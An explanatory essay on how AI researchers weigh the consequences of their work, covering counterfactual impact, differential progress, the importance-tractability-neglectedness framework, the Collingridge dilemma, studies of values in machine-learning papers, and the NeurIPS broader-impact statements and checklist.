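# How AI researchers judge whether their work will matter for safety and for society

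## What it means to judge research by its consequences

Judging research by its consequences means asking what it changes in the world, for better or worse. This is a separate question from whether the research is original or correct. For example, a new training method can make medical software more reliable, and the same method can help someone run a disinformation campaign. The question of consequences comes up for almost every AI researcher deciding what to work on.

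Suppose a researcher has two years of funding and must choose between two projects, and wants to pick the one that will do more good. One would get a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to give true answers more often. The other would build an anomaly detector, a program that monitors an AI system and raises an alarm when the system meets a situation unlike its training or starts to behave oddly. Suppose also that hundreds of people already work on truthful answers and only a handful on anomaly detection.

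The effects of research on society and on safety need their own estimate, separate from citation counts. Citations are easy to count, but they measure scientific impact, meaning the use that other researchers make of a result when they cite the paper or extend the method. A method can collect thousands of citations while its main effect outside research is to make a chatbot more popular, and an anomaly detector that few academics read about could prevent an accident at a company that installs it. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points to the US National Science Foundation, which assesses grant applications on "intellectual merit" and, separately, on "broader impacts". Some scientists welcome the broader-impacts criterion as a reason to reflect on their work, while others find it confusing or a burden.

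What someone can learn about a project's consequences, and do about them, also depends on when they ask. Before a project starts, researchers can still change anything about it but know very little about the results. At publication they know the results, but can only decide how to write them up and whether to release them. Years later the evidence is much better, but it is too late to choose. Prunkl and colleagues show that existing procedures apply at different stages. University boards that protect human subjects review projects early, but look only at the effects of the research process itself. Funders also review projects early and ask about later uses, though they mostly invite applicants to list benefits. Conference reviewers see the work after it is finished. None of these groups goes back to the project five or ten years later.

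### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happened because of it and what would have happened without it. Even famous work can have little counterfactual impact. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, an essay on an online forum about progress, argues that the discovery had a huge influence but that Scheele added relatively little, because Priestley would have discovered oxygen anyway. The essay contrasts Scheele with Richard Montague, who brought tools from logic into the study of meaning in language. In the writer's view, nobody else would have made that connection for a long time.

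John Wentworth concludes from this, in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024), that researchers who want high counterfactual impact should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making, rather than the well-known cases where several people made the same discovery at about the same time. One reader of the oxygen essay objected to writing off the runner-up's effort as waste, because a team that has nearly made a discovery can immediately understand it and start building on it when a rival publishes. That seems right, so the gap between first and second place somewhat understates what a crowded field produces.

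*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers evidence on how often someone else would have done the same work. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein found a similar figure, 2.9%, among teams working out protein structures between 1999 and 2017. Clancy then calculates that if a researcher drops an idea, and the chance of somebody else publishing it is 2 to 3% each year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is between 54 and 67%, so an ordinary paper may well be one that nobody else would have written.

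Ideas that look promising in advance, however, attract competitors. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that more than one team had solved drew 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest. With a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, a figure Clancy uses for illustration, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12%. This is only a rough guide, because the yearly chance may rise or fall as researchers make related discoveries, and none of the data come from machine learning, where many teams can work on a popular idea at once. But for the researcher with two projects, this reasoning counts against the one on truthful answers, because everybody can see that the goal is important.

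Much research produces a result that someone else would have reached later, so its author can take credit only for the time gained. Suppose an anomaly detector prevents 10 units of harm a year over 20 years of use, or 200 units in all. If no one else would have built it in that time, the inventor's counterfactual impact is the full 200 units. If another team would have published the same detector two years later, the impact is 20 units, the harm prevented in those two years. Usually nobody knows which case holds, so the sensible figure is an average over the possibilities, which is about 159 units if the chance of rediscovery is 2.5% each year and about 88 if it is 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in work for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the same idea in a formula for the value of research, where success is valued by the benefit of having a solution this year instead of next.

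### Safety, capabilities and the order of inventions

Getting a result two years earlier can matter a great deal if something dangerous is due in those two years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about technology in general in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that some people will break bans on commercially attractive technologies, and that with a technology such as a self-replicating weapon, a single violation could be fatal. But people can partly control how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, vaccines and diagnostic tests should be developed before biological weapons.

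AI's place in the sequence was less obvious. In the same paper, Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that superintelligence could help people manage the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. People who accept the principle can therefore still disagree about whether to speed up AI or slow it down.

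Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, argues that much of the principle would survive even if every important technology arrived sooner or later (an assumption called the technology completion conjecture), because the order could still vary. People could in principle have invented vaccines before long sea voyages, and the Americas would then have escaped massive pandemics, though nobody can rerun history to check this. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take their model from a more recent precedent, low-emission energy, where people are trying to get a cleaner technology into use in time to limit the harm from older ones.

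According to Convergence Analysis, a research group, Muehlhauser and Salamon extended the idea beyond technology to "differential intellectual progress", which includes philosophy and basic science, and many people now simply say "differential progress". Muehlhauser and Salamon also applied the idea to AI: they wanted knowledge of how to make AI safe to grow faster than knowledge of how to make it capable.

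Judging research by its consequences requires distinguishing gains in safety from gains in capabilities. Capabilities are what an AI system can do across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding or answering questions. Safety research aims to reduce harm from AI systems, whether from accident, misuse or loss of human control. Because safety research is defined by its aim, the same project can also improve capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give truthfulness as an example. A language model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, which is an ordinary gain in capabilities. It can also become better calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, or more honest, so that it asserts only what it holds to be true. They advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

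Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that arises as a side effect of safety research. They do not treat the gain as bad in itself. A more intelligent model avoids more mistakes but is also more useful to someone with bad intentions, so the effect on safety is mixed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, produces such gains because people prefer smarter models.

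In AI, differential progress means improving safety by more than ordinary gains in capabilities would have. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how well image-recognition models detect anomalies against how accurately they classify ordinary images. The more accurate models were also better at detecting anomalies, even though no one had tried to make them so. A new detection method therefore deserves credit only for improvement beyond that trend, which some methods in the plot do achieve. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure and report effects on both safety and capabilities, and others have since turned this approach into statistical tests.

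Some researchers reply that they have to advance capabilities in order to study the dangers of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and study what those people build. This argument is persuasive as long as outsiders can use the newest models, but it is less persuasive for problems that appear only in systems a company doesn't share.

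Even a project that yields two units of safety for every unit of capabilities may not be worth doing, because it also brings dangerous systems nearer. If some safety problems take a fixed number of years to solve, however many people work on them, the project leaves less time to solve them. Whether the project is worth doing depends on how much of the remaining safety work is of this kind, and nobody has a good measure of that.

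### The value of one more researcher

The choice between the two projects is partly a choice between fields, and for that there is a standard calculation. It rests on three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. A precise version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that advises people on their careers. (The guide uses the words "scale" and "solvability" for importance and tractability.) Each factor is a ratio:

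- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in researchers
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in researchers ÷ one extra researcher

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra researcher. Defining the factors so that they cancel also helps prevent double counting, because each consideration belongs to only one of them.

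Here is the calculation for the two projects. Every number is invented, and a "unit" is an arbitrary amount of good.

| | Problem A: truthful answers | Problem B: anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Good done if solved completely | 1,000 units | 300 units |
| Researchers at present | 500 | 20 |
| Importance: good done per 1% solved | 10 units | 3 units |
| Tractability: share solved by 1% more researchers | 0.05% | 0.05% |
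| Neglectedness: increase from one more person | 0.2% | 5% |
| Good done by one more person | 0.1 unit | 0.75 unit |

Problem A matters more than three times as much as problem B, but one more person does seven and a half times as much good on B. This is because a newcomer enlarges B's group of 20 by 5% and A's group of 500 by only 0.2%. The comparison assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the first people in a field take the best opportunities. Cotton-Barratt models the chance that one more unit of resources solves a problem as k/z, where z is everything invested so far and k is a constant. As people move into problem B its advantage shrinks, and once 150 researchers work on it, one more person does no more good there than on A. For the same reason, 80,000 Hours tells large coordinated groups to spread out over several problems.

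Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the same three factors to AI safety researchers and suggest signs to look for. A problem is more likely to be tractable if it has a benchmark (a standard test of progress) and researchers are improving their scores on it. It is more likely to be neglected if it concerns rare disasters or the far future, or if colleagues do not think it respectable.

Neglect is a good sign only when other people have a poor reason for avoiding the problem. 80,000 Hours notes that few scientists try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many of them believe the problem is very hard. The calculation also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Suppose problem A contains a smaller problem, say calibration, worth 200 units, with 20 people working on it. One more person there does 0.5 unit of good, five times the figure for A as a whole, even though the researcher's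 project is the same. Carefully chosen narrow problems will therefore tend to score higher than broad ones.

The three ratios leave out some things, including harm. If publishing an anomaly detector also helped attackers learn which behaviour escapes notice, and this did 0.7 unit of damage per researcher, the net good on problem B would drop to 0.05 and problem A would rank higher. The ratios also leave out capabilities externalities, which the researcher has to estimate separately.

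These figures also leave out personal fit. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. A researcher who would be average at anomaly detection but eight times better than average at work on truthful answers would do 0.8 unit of good on truthful answers and 0.75 on anomaly detection, and should probably choose truthful answers after all.

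Multiplying estimates also multiplies their uncertainty. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100. The gap between 0.1 and 0.75 is less than two points on that scale, too small for a confident ranking. 80,000 Hours also says that its scores sometimes make one problem look 10,000 times more pressing than another, but that the real differences are not that large. The arithmetic is most useful for finding very large gaps and for helping two people who disagree see which number they disagree about.

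### From a paper to an outcome

The tractability figure in the table summarizes assumptions about how research leads to benefit. A theory of change states those assumptions as a chain of steps from a piece of research to its intended outcome. For the anomaly detector, the steps might be that the researcher publishes a detector that raises few false alarms, companies install it because it is cheap, and an operator responds to a warning by shutting down a system that was about to do damage. If companies never install the detector, or operators have learned to ignore alarms, the later steps fail however good the paper was.

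Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding too neat a causal chain from research to safety. Accidents in complex systems seldom have a single root cause, and requiring every project to address a particular failure directly would exclude work that helps indirectly. Research can make safety features cheaper, so that later designers include more of them. It can change what researchers in a field regard as normal practice. It can also provide methods for use in a crisis, when governments adopt whatever is available. They suggest that anomaly detection might by then be simple and reliable enough to write into regulation. This leniency is risky because researchers can claim that almost any project improves the culture of its field. If they write out how they expect a project to improve safety, critics can at least challenge a particular step.

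The steps furthest from the paper are the hardest to predict. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early, when people could still change it easily, and that once the effects are plain, the technology has become slow and expensive to change. This is now usually called the Collingridge dilemma. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have altered its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Now everybody knows about the harms, but so much else depends on cars that change is very hard.

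Some evidence suggests that researchers struggle with the early side of the dilemma. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscientists had to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects when they applied for grants. Very few wrote about the environment, and none wrote about future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". They also said that nobody had given them guidance on how to assess impacts, so the result may reflect a lack of training as much as the limits of foresight.

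Policymakers face the same difficulty with AI today. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), stress his related advice to keep several technical options open so that society does not come to depend on one. Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can tell how much is worth spending without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said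 could not be known.

Croy thinks predictability is a matter of degree. The electric car was in a sense a new technology in 1990, but people could predict its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of the car. Much AI research is probably similar. A researcher who builds an anomaly detector today can learn from how earlier alarms fared in other industries, but not from AI systems that don't yet exist. When knowledge is this incomplete, Croy recommends pursuing varied approaches, at least some of them easy to reverse, and narrowing them down as predictions start to come true.

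## What influential machine-learning papers count as a contribution

Few influential machine-learning papers contain anything like these estimates. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers and found no mention of any need of society in 68 of them and no mention of any possible harm in 98. The newest papers date from 2019, the year before the NeurIPS conference first required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, so the figures are historical and describe what researchers chose to write before they were asked about consequences.

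### What authors praised in their own work

Birhane and colleagues selected the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. These are two leading machine-learning conferences, and having a paper accepted at either greatly helps a researcher's career. The researchers chose highly cited papers because they show what others in the field reward and imitate, but this also makes the sample a poor guide to the average paper.

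Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences. They marked every "value" in a sentence, meaning a property that the authors treated as desirable in a piece of research. They started from seven ethical principles and user rights, and added a new value to the list whenever authors praised something that was not yet on it. The list eventually came to 59 values, and these were the most common:

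| Value | Share of papers | What authors typically claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 96% | The method scores higher than earlier ones on a test |
| Generalization | 89% | It works on several datasets, tasks or applications |
| Building on past work | 88% | It extends or improves on known methods |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% | Experiments support the claims with numbers |
| Efficiency | 84% | It needs less data, time, memory or money |
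| Novelty | 77% | Nobody has done this before |

No authors mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the annotators were looking for ethical principles of this kind.

The annotators also graded how well authors connected their work to a need of society. In 17 papers the authors named a need but did not explain how their work would help meet it. In 11 they gave some explanation, and in only 4 a rigorous one. Authors who mentioned real-world uses mostly did so in the introduction and rarely came back to them. One paper contained a discussion of harm, and another mentioned it in passing. The 98 papers that did not mention harm included work on face-swapping, generating video and identifying people in images.

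These judgements are partly subjective, so 40 of the papers had two annotators each. The annotators agreed on 87% of their decisions about values, but this figure probably overstates their agreement, because most sentences express only a few values and two annotators also count as agreeing when both leave a value unmarked. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.45 for the values, 0.60 for the grades on social need and 0.79 for the grades on harm. The finding that almost none of the papers mention harm is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage for novelty.

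Birhane and colleagues also conclude that authors define these values in ways that concentrate power among those who already have it. For example, "efficiency" usually meant being able to train bigger models or use bigger datasets with the same resources. Only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency also praised needing few resources. Over the same decade, the share of papers with a corporate author or funding rose from 45% to 79%. These counts support the conclusion only indirectly, because a cheaper training method can help a small university laboratory as well as Google, whatever its inventors intended.

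In influential machine-learning papers, authors used words such as "success", "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy. A researcher who picks up this habit can come to treat a better score as a benefit in itself, without asking who gains from it.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a later measurement. It tracked ten values in 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022, using lists of words that signal each value instead of human readers. Performance, generalizability and novelty again stood out in AI fields such as computer vision. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, but Jiang and colleagues do not say which seven, so it is unclear whether "societal implications" was one of them. Researchers are also unlikely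 to discuss harm in an abstract. Neither study covers papers published after 2022.

### How researchers look for unintended consequences

Authors may think about consequences without writing them down, so for *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities. Half were professors, and the rest were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. All did applied work, nine worked mainly in AI, and nine had released a system to the public. The questions were about "unintended consequences", which include both foreseeable side effects and complete surprises.

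All 20 interviewees said that researchers should consider such consequences, and 18 could recall some from their own work, but none routinely looked for them in their projects. Ten said they did not spend enough time considering them, and four said they spent none. These admissions are better evidence than the general agreement, because it is easy to tell an interviewer that ethics is important.

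The researchers tried to anticipate problems mainly when they had to, for example when writing a grant application, an application to a university ethics board or an ethics statement for a conference. Occasionally a colleague raised a doubt in a meeting. One adviser turned down a doctoral student's idea because people could misuse it. Many researchers reacted only after something had gone wrong, and 13 described how this had changed their later decisions. One changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about the project. Another released a demonstration that attracted over a million hostile inputs, and spent nights fixing it and answering critics. Nobody on that team had expected the public to try a research prototype.

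The interviews suggest several reasons why researchers do not consider their work's effects on society earlier. They had no method for doing so, and none had used existing brainstorming aids such as Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts. Some relied on ethics boards, although these do not review later effects on society. Junior researchers relied on their advisers, while some professors assumed students had learned about the subject in ethics courses.

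Many researchers also thought their own work was harmless because they meant well or because it was only a prototype, but none could say when a prototype would need a closer look. This is a practical form of the Collingridge dilemma, since a researcher who waits until the effects are obvious may have already released the system.

Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, found much the same in companies. They interviewed 25 researchers in the summer of 2023, nearly all from industry. All but two confused the social effects of research with research integrity or the protection of study participants. Sixteen said they began to think about a paper's impact statement only when the deadline was close. Both sets of interviews are small and more than three years old, but their findings are close even though the researchers had different employers and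 faced different pressures.

### What publication, hiring and funding reward

Some of this neglect is a response to what the profession rewards. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) contrasts methods-driven researchers, who look for general algorithms that score well on standard benchmarks, with application-driven researchers, who start from a particular problem and the people who have it. For example, mapping land from satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, but a benchmark that measures only accuracy misses what each user needs. Someone mapping land needs an algorithm that takes little compute to run over large areas, and an ecologist needs to know how uncertain each identification is.

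According to Rolnick and colleagues, reviewers often ask application-driven researchers for results on familiar benchmarks, even when the benchmark data look nothing like the application's data. Reviewers also dismiss fields such as agriculture and healthcare as niche. They may treat a method's simplicity as a flaw, or assume that if it works so well "someone must have done it before". An anomaly detector designed for one hospital's equipment and tested on that hospital's records would invite most of these objections.

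Hiring makes the problem worse. Application-driven researchers may spend months collecting data and earning the trust of the people they work with, so they publish fewer papers, and often publish outside the main machine-learning conferences. Hiring committees often don't know how to judge their work. Students notice which papers get rejected and choose their projects accordingly, and some of them later become reviewers. Rolnick and colleagues argue from experience and do not report rejection rates, so the size of the bias is unclear. They also acknowledge that some applications harm society, so rewarding applied work would not necessarily reward beneficial work.

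The academics whom Do and colleagues interviewed complained mostly about speed. Universities reward frequent publication, and time spent on possible harms delays the next paper. One professor said that AI researchers can start a project and finish a paper within three months. Funding affects which projects researchers choose and how they describe them. One interviewee said that grant applicants usually present impact in a positive light because they want the money. Another had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and said, "that is kind of why they were funding us".

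Companies reward research that goes into products, and many of the researchers in Deng and colleagues' study thought their work had social impact only if it did. That gave them a reason to think about harm when their work was close to going into a product, but some never learned whether a product team had used it, and others had no say in how it was used. Speaking up could also be risky. A junior researcher working on face-swapping worried about misuse, especially by minors, but kept quiet so as not to be a "buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another researcher said layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising concerns with managers.

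Conferences can change some of these rewards. NeurIPS (2026) has authors choose a contribution type for each submission, such as theory or "use-inspired" work on a specific real-world application. The review form is the same for every type, but NeurIPS tells reviewers to interpret its criteria according to the type chosen. This should make it harder to reject a crop-monitoring method merely because it is about crops. It does less to reward social benefit, because "use-inspired" covers any real-world application, whether beneficial or harmful.

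### What silence about society does and does not prove

Many researchers would reply that basic research has uses that no one can name in advance. One paper in Birhane and colleagues' sample describes fast algorithms for "projecting a vector onto the ℓ1-ball", a mathematical operation that can form a small part of many different systems. A paragraph about its effects on society would have applied equally well to thousands of other papers. Applied work can also find uses far from its original purpose. Rolnick and colleagues give the example of Fourier neural operators, which researchers developed for the equations of fluid flow and others now use to predict the properties of materials. Some researchers go further and argue that breakthroughs never have a theory of change in advance.

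The checklist that accompanies *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) says that the conference expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to particular applications, but it tells authors to point out any "direct path" to a harmful use. That seems a sensible place to draw the line. The ℓ1-ball paper could reasonably leave out harmful uses, but anyone who writes a face-swapping paper already knows one way people will misuse it.

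Authors may also have considered social impact without mentioning it in the paper. Conference papers are short, and authors use the space to persuade reviewers. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which Rubambiza and others found that computing researchers may care a lot about social impact but play it down to satisfy collaborators, funders and reviewers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that authors change what they publish more readily than what they study. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes an ideal, which it traces back to the 1960s, that scientists should keep social and political values out of their work. A researcher who holds this ideal might choose a project for its benefit to patients but think it improper to say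 so in the paper.

Researchers do sometimes explain such choices in print. In medical imaging, researchers disagree about whether to use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) found detailed justifications in this field both for using these models and for avoiding them. Authors may be more willing to defend a choice when they expect colleagues to question it.

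Birhane and colleagues' counts are therefore good evidence of what authors expected reviewers to value, but much weaker evidence of what the authors cared about. The interviews by Do and colleagues help to fill this gap, but they support only half of the defence. The researchers interviewed did care about consequences, but this had not led them to look for any, even though they all did applied work, whose uses are easier to guess than those of theoretical work.

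The argument that the effects of basic research are unpredictable applies to benefits as well as harms. If nobody can foresee what the research will lead to, researchers have no more basis for promising benefits in a grant application than for predicting harm.

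## The NeurIPS experiment: asking every author to discuss broader impact

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every submission, including pure theory, to discuss how the work might harm society as well as benefit it. Birhane and colleagues found such a discussion in almost no influential paper. The conference replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021. Several groups have since studied what authors wrote, and their studies provide unusually good evidence of what happens when a whole field has to write about the consequences of its work.

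### From a blog post to a rule

*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first posted on a computing blog in 2018, proposed that authors discuss the negative as well as the positive consequences of their work in the papers they submit, so that peer review would cover both. Authors normally mentioned only the positive ones. Including the negative ones would show colleagues what could go wrong and might prompt research on preventing it.

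Two years later NeurIPS adopted much the same idea and linked to the proposal on its website. The organisers reasoned that machine learning now affected so many people that researchers had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". Authors had to write a section on the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit, and anyone submitting a very theoretical paper could write that it was not applicable. For help, NeurIPS pointed authors to two unofficial guides and to a paper from the year before that had ended with a similar passage.

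NeurIPS did not make clear what would happen to a paper with a poor statement. It told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of the statement, but its call for papers warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Reviewers could flag papers that worried them, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. According to Prunkl and colleagues, NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic data. But Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone that year, so the four may have had other faults too. Either way, a poor statement put very few of the more than 9,400 submissions at risk of rejection.

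*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. More than 75% of those who had submitted thought reviewers had completely ignored the broader impact statements, and almost 90% said it was unclear how reviewers would assess them. The great majority had spent less than two hours on their statements. The respondents were volunteers who answered a notice on social media, email lists and chat channels, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the thousands of other authors.

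### What Prunkl and colleagues expected

Early in 2021, before the main studies of the statements appeared, Prunkl and colleagues set out what the requirement might achieve and how it might go wrong. They argued in its favour that researchers are well placed to see the technical limits of their own methods and to guess some of the applications. If researchers write these down at publication, lawmakers get more time to prepare, and other researchers can look for a fix before anyone releases a product. Researchers who have to think about consequences every year might also start choosing different projects. And if hundreds of authors independently name the same risk, policymakers can be more confident that experts take it seriously.

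However, few computer scientists are trained to predict social change, which is difficult even for specialist social scientists. Prunkl and colleagues compare the requirement to asking an ethicist whether a fairness algorithm is computationally feasible. A confident paragraph from someone without the expertise could make the subject look easy, or reassure readers about a risk that deserved more attention. Some authors also had an employer to protect, which gave them a reason to mention only minor risks.

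They also worried that the section could teach people to treat ethics as something to add at the end, because authors wrote it after the research and placed it after the paper's conclusion. The funding body UK Research and Innovation had dropped the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project.

Prunkl and colleagues thought that NeurIPS could overcome these problems with more effort. They suggested publishing example statements, giving prizes for the best statements and putting authors in touch with experts from other fields. The experiment with nanoscientists gives some support to the last suggestion, since the participants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

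### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. The average statement was 169 words long, about seven sentences. To find out how many authors had opted out, they counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 statements, or 10% of the total, as opting out, including 45 doubtful cases. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

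| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 words |

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something, even though NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. This is some evidence of goodwill, or at least of a wish to avoid annoying reviewers.

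Affiliation made less difference than subject. Authors opted out of discussing broader impact in 11% of purely academic papers, 9% of papers with both academic and company authors, and 7% of purely industrial ones, though the last figure comes from only eight statements. Statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States, compared with 135 for papers from China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including different attitudes to AI ethics and the requirement to write in English.

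The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced that year. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. It shows what a team can produce when it assigns people to the job, but it is weak evidence that the requirement helped, because OpenAI might have written much of it anyway.

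Ashurst and colleagues compared harms with benefits by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared 1.3 times and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times. They call the measure crude, since an author can describe a benefit, such as helping hospitals, without using any of these words. The true imbalance is probably larger, because authors usually have to spell out a harm but can leave a benefit implicit.

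Word counts are a poor measure of a statement's quality. Nanayakkara and colleagues instead read 300 statements chosen at random. One researcher grouped passages into themes and regularly discussed the groupings with the other two. They stopped at 300 because new statements added very little. The most common kind of impact was efficiency (30% of statements), followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% mentioned the environment and 6% mentioned jobs.

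Some authors evidently used the new section to praise their method again, writing that it was faster or more accurate without explaining who would benefit. Efficiency also ranks high among the values that Birhane and colleagues found in influential papers. Other authors mentioned only benefits, or added a single sentence about misuse at the end. One team, for example, described the advantages of its work and then noted that people could use any reinforcement learning method, including this one, for military purposes.

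The best passages were much more specific. One team had developed an algorithm for planning the work of community health workers. They pointed out that a worker who entered data wrongly could get a wrong recommendation. They also worried that, because the algorithm could plan for thousands of cases at once, far more than a person could, health services might be tempted to replace visits with automated calls or texts and cut the workers' jobs. A health service could respond by checking the data and deciding in advance which visits a person must make.

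At the other extreme, some authors wrote that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society and gave no reason. They took the wording almost directly from the conference's instructions. The claim may be true of a proof about abstract functions, but readers can't tell whether the authors considered the question carefully or not at all.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked for advice on preventing harm. About a fifth of the authors suggested ways to use their work, or AI in general, more safely, such as having a person check a medical system's output. Only 24% of the statements indicated who should act. Almost two-thirds mentioned who might be affected by the work, though often in terms as vague as "healthcare". Only 10% mentioned when the effects might arrive, rarely in more detail than "immediate" or "long-term".

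Even so, a comparison with earlier papers favours the requirement. Only two of the 100 influential papers that Birhane and colleagues studied mentioned harm, whereas 80% of the 2020 statements contained at least one synonym of "negative". The samples and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a change this large is very unlikely to be an accident. Most authors wrote about harm when NeurIPS told them to, but it is much less certain that they thought hard about it.

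### From a required section to a checklist

The next year's organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist covering reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and effects on society. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed broader impact. Authors had to complete the checklist, but answering "no" to the question about negative impacts was not grounds for rejection. The organisers told reviewers to reward authors who were open about possible harms.

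NeurIPS (2021) presented the checklist as a way of consolidating the previous year's effort, but a change in how pages were counted discouraged longer discussions. In 2020 the section didn't count toward the page limit, so authors could write as much as they liked. From 2021 any discussion in the main text counted. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space to discuss social impact, but as Ashurst and colleagues point out, they could use it for another experiment instead.

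Liu and colleagues wrote a program that searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and extracted the passages that followed. It found a discussion in 768 papers, or 33%. The year before, every published paper had a broader impact section, and 90% contained a real attempt. The program may have missed discussions that used other words, but Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers it had passed over and found none. That sample is small, but even if the program missed a discussion in a fifth of the 1,566, fewer than half of the 2021 papers would have had one. The passages in the main text had also become shorter, with a median of 113 words.

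Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 discussions to see whether authors thought they could do anything about the harms they named. Many attributed the harms to something outside their own work. In 14% of the statements they blamed malicious users, and in 18% they warned that using the method in the wrong setting could cause harm. Others left the problem to practitioners, telling them to take "care" without saying how, or argued that their paper was no worse than the rest of its field. One team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, wrote that all such methods raise fairness and privacy issues and that theirs added no new ones.

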